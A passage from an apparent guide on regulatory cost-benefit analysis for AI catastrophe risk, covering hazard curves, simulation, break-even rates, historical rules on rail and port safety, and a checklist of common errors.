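There is far less evidence about forecasts for 2046. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's study of experts, presented no data that bore directly on forecasting beyond three to five years. Smaller exercises asked for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, on subjects such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Those subjects change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance, but AI changes too fast for that, so good results on them would be weak evidence that long-range AI forecasts are accurate. An agency should give the answers for 2031 more weight than those for 2046, for instance by putting a wider range around the later figures.

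### Choosing a central curve and its alternatives

Even with a direct survey, the agency has to choose a main estimate and explain it. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious," and judges have generally wanted a reason for each important choice in the analysis, not proof that the choice was correct. An unexplained constant rate would therefore be hard to defend. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. That doctrine did not cover economic analysis, but judges may become less deferential there too.

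Until an agency has its own survey, LEAP's arrival dates with no lag make a reasonable central curve, because they come from a broad panel and tie the danger to AI's capability. The agency should state that it is assuming no lag, and report at least one curve that rises throughout the period and one that puts most of the risk early, such as the fast arrival timeline. Against a cost of $5 billion, the hypothetical rule passes on the central and fast curves at both discount rates but fails on the rising one.

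A simulation can combine uncertainty about the curve with uncertainty about the total risk. In the following example, the total risk through 2100 is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 10 percent. The LEAP curve has a weight of 40 percent, and the rising, constant and fast curves have 20 percent each. All figures use a 3 percent discount rate.

| What varies | Mean benefit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Total only, with the LEAP curve | $16 billion | $3.0–30.1 billion |
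| Total and curve, drawn separately | $16.3 billion | $0.5–66.9 billion |

Varying the curve as well as the total hardly changes the mean, but the highest result is more than 130 times the lowest, compared with ten times when only the total varies. An agency that simulated only the total would report much too narrow a range. When both vary, there is a one in three chance that the rule's benefits fall short of its $5 billion cost.

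Drawing the total and the curve separately ignores that people who expect advanced AI soon tend to be more worried about it. Suppose the fast curve always comes with a 10 percent total, the LEAP and constant curves with 5 percent, and the rising curve with 1 percent. The mean benefit rises to $21.6 billion, even though the average total is slightly lower than before. Drawing each respondent's total and curve together preserves this link.

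The weights on the curves are also judgments, and readers can overlook them when a simulation runs thousands of draws. The agency should print the weights next to the result.

### Finding the break-even rate

A break-even analysis avoids most of these judgments by working backward from the cost. If C is the present value of the cost and A is the sum of the discount factors for the twenty years, the constant annual chance at which benefits equal costs is approximately:

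q = C / (r × L × A)

At a 3 percent discount rate, A is 14.88. For a rule that costs $5 billion, removes a tenth of the hazard and guards against a $10 trillion loss, q is 0.034 percent a year, or about one in 3,000. The 5 percent forecast implies a constant rate of 0.069 percent a year, roughly twice q, so the rule passes.

If developers pay the whole cost at the start, its present value is also $5 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, and the break-even rate rises to 0.047 percent. If they pay in equal yearly amounts, the discount rate doesn't affect the break-even rate, because discounting reduces costs and benefits in the same proportion.

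The agency can also find the break-even point for curves that are not constant. The next table shows how high the risk must be on each curve for the rule to cover its $5 billion cost at 3 percent.

| Hazard curve | Break-even chance, 2027–2046 | Break-even chance through 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from zero | 0.74% | 9.7% |
| Constant | 0.67% | 2.5% |
| LEAP arrival dates, no lag | 0.68% | 1.7% |
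| Fast arrival, no lag | 0.67% | 0.7% |

The break-even chance through 2100 varies by a factor of 13, but the break-even chance for the analysis period varies much less. Even if the whole risk fell in a single year, it would be between 0.52 percent, for 2027, and 0.90 percent, for 2046. An agency should therefore report the break-even chance over the twenty years, which readers can compare with survey answers for 2046 without choosing a curve. The forecaster who gave 1.8 percent by that date would support the rule, since that is twice the highest break-even figure.

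Break-even analysis does not show whether the true risk exceeds the break-even rate, and it depends on the other inputs as much as any benefit estimate does. If the rule removed only a twentieth of the hazard, the break-even rate would double to about 0.068 percent, almost exactly the rate implied by the 5 percent forecast. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the US population, a loss of more than $400 trillion, the break-even chance over twenty years would fall below 0.02 percent. An official who doubts the rule's effectiveness needs a table of break-even rates for several values of r and L.

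A single break-even rate also does not show how strict a rule should be, because each step up in strictness needs its own. Suppose a tougher version removes 20 percent of the hazard and costs $16 billion. It breaks even at about 0.054 percent a year, so it too passes if the hazard is 0.069 percent. But it costs $11 billion more than the original rule and removes only another 10 percent of the hazard. That extra step breaks even at about 0.074 percent, so the agency should prefer the original rule.

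### How agencies have handled rare disasters

In 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed and burned in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) then issued *Hazardous Materials* (2015), a rule that set new standards for tank cars and limited how railroads could operate trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid.

The agency estimated damage from ordinary accidents and disasters separately. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency expected more than $4.1 billion in damages over twenty years without the rule, based on the historical record, and said that high-consequence events could cause up to $12.6 billion in damage. Both figures are undiscounted.

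The rule had net benefits only if the agency counted the benefit of preventing high-consequence events. The American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* gives total benefits of $0.9 billion to $2.9 billion and net costs of as much as $1.6 billion, which implies a cost of about $2.5 billion. On these figures, about 80 percent of the assumed benefit from preventing those events had to be real for the rule to break even. Reporting that percentage would have been more informative than reporting the range.

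The Mercatus Center's *Hazardous Materials* had already objected that the case for the proposed rule depended on an event rate of ten accidents in twenty years, each causing more than $1 billion in damage and at least one causing more than $6 billion. At that rate, the chance of a decade without such an accident would be only 0.7 percent, so regulators could soon detect a serious overestimate. A decade without an AI catastrophe would be very weak evidence that a forecast was too high.

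The Mercatus Center also objected that the agency had counted derailments in Canada but not Canadian shipments. Counting accidents without the traffic that produced them inflates the rate. An AI analysis would make the same mistake if it counted incidents worldwide but divided them by the number of American users.

Another objection was that the accident rate for crude oil had fallen by nearly 88 percent between 2009 and 2013, while shipments had grown by 3,900 percent. If that rate is per shipment, the number of accidents still rose almost fivefold, because there were 40 times as many shipments. A benefit estimate must be based on the annual number of accidents. The risk per use of AI systems could likewise fall while the annual hazard rises, if use grows fast enough.

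The dispute continued after the rule became final. Congress required a review of the provision on electronically controlled brakes, and PHMSA and the Federal Railroad Administration published a revised impact analysis of it. The government repealed the brake requirement in 2018.

Port security has even less history to draw on. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC)—Reader Requirements* (2016) required some ports and vessels to check workers' identity cards electronically. The Coast Guard later delayed the rule by three years for three categories of facilities, including those that handle certain dangerous cargoes in bulk, and commissioned a RAND report to identify which of these facilities the rule affected. The report, which the Coast Guard released in 2022, includes a risk model for assessing the facilities and a cost-benefit analysis. Such a model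 can help an agency decide where a rule should apply even if nobody knows how often attacks will happen. An AI regulator could similarly rank systems by danger, but it would still need an absolute rate, or a break-even rate, to show that the rule was worth its cost.

The federal terrorism insurance program handles the lack of historical data by describing an attack in detail. For 2024, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers estimate the loss but not the probability of the attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the method to AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and loss for each.

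Asking about specific scenarios could improve the loss figure, which surveys rarely ask about, and might uncover dangers nobody has thought of. However, the case for it rests on a mathematical model, and vividness alone can raise people's estimates. Scenarios can also overlap, so an agency that added up their probabilities could count the same catastrophe twice. The agency should report the scenario total beside the direct survey answer as a check, not as a replacement.

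### A checklist of errors

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The analyst divided a high cumulative probability by the number of years. | Compounding the annual chance does not return the original forecast. |
| The analyst did not rebase an old forecast. | The divisor is the number of years from the rule's start, but the probability runs from the survey date. |
| The analyst treated a conditional forecast as unconditional. | The survey question contains "if" or "assuming," and the analysis gives no probability for the condition. |
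| The event does not match the loss. | The loss is far above or below the threshold in the survey question. |
| The rule gets credit for reducing other risks. | The survey question does not mention AI. |
| The analyst combined incompatible surveys or dates. | The hazard rate is negative in some interval, or the implied post-arrival risk is one that neither group holds. |
| The analyst expected a rising trend to raise near-term risk without changing the total. | The hazard never falls, yet more than 27 percent of the cumulative hazard through 2100 comes before 2047. |
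| The analyst used a geometric mean for an expected benefit. | One forecaster's switch from 1 percent to one in a billion wipes out most of the benefit. |
| The simulation varies the total but not the curve. | Every draw puts the same share of the risk before 2047. |
| The analyst placed all losses at the end of the period. | Adding years to the analysis lowers the estimated benefit. |
| The rule postpones the catastrophe but gets credit for preventing it. | The cumulative probability through 2100 is the same with and without the rule. |
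| The analyst compared two rules over different years. | Delaying a rule raises its estimated benefit. |
| The event count and the exposure do not match. | The accidents come from a wider area than the traffic or users in the denominator. |
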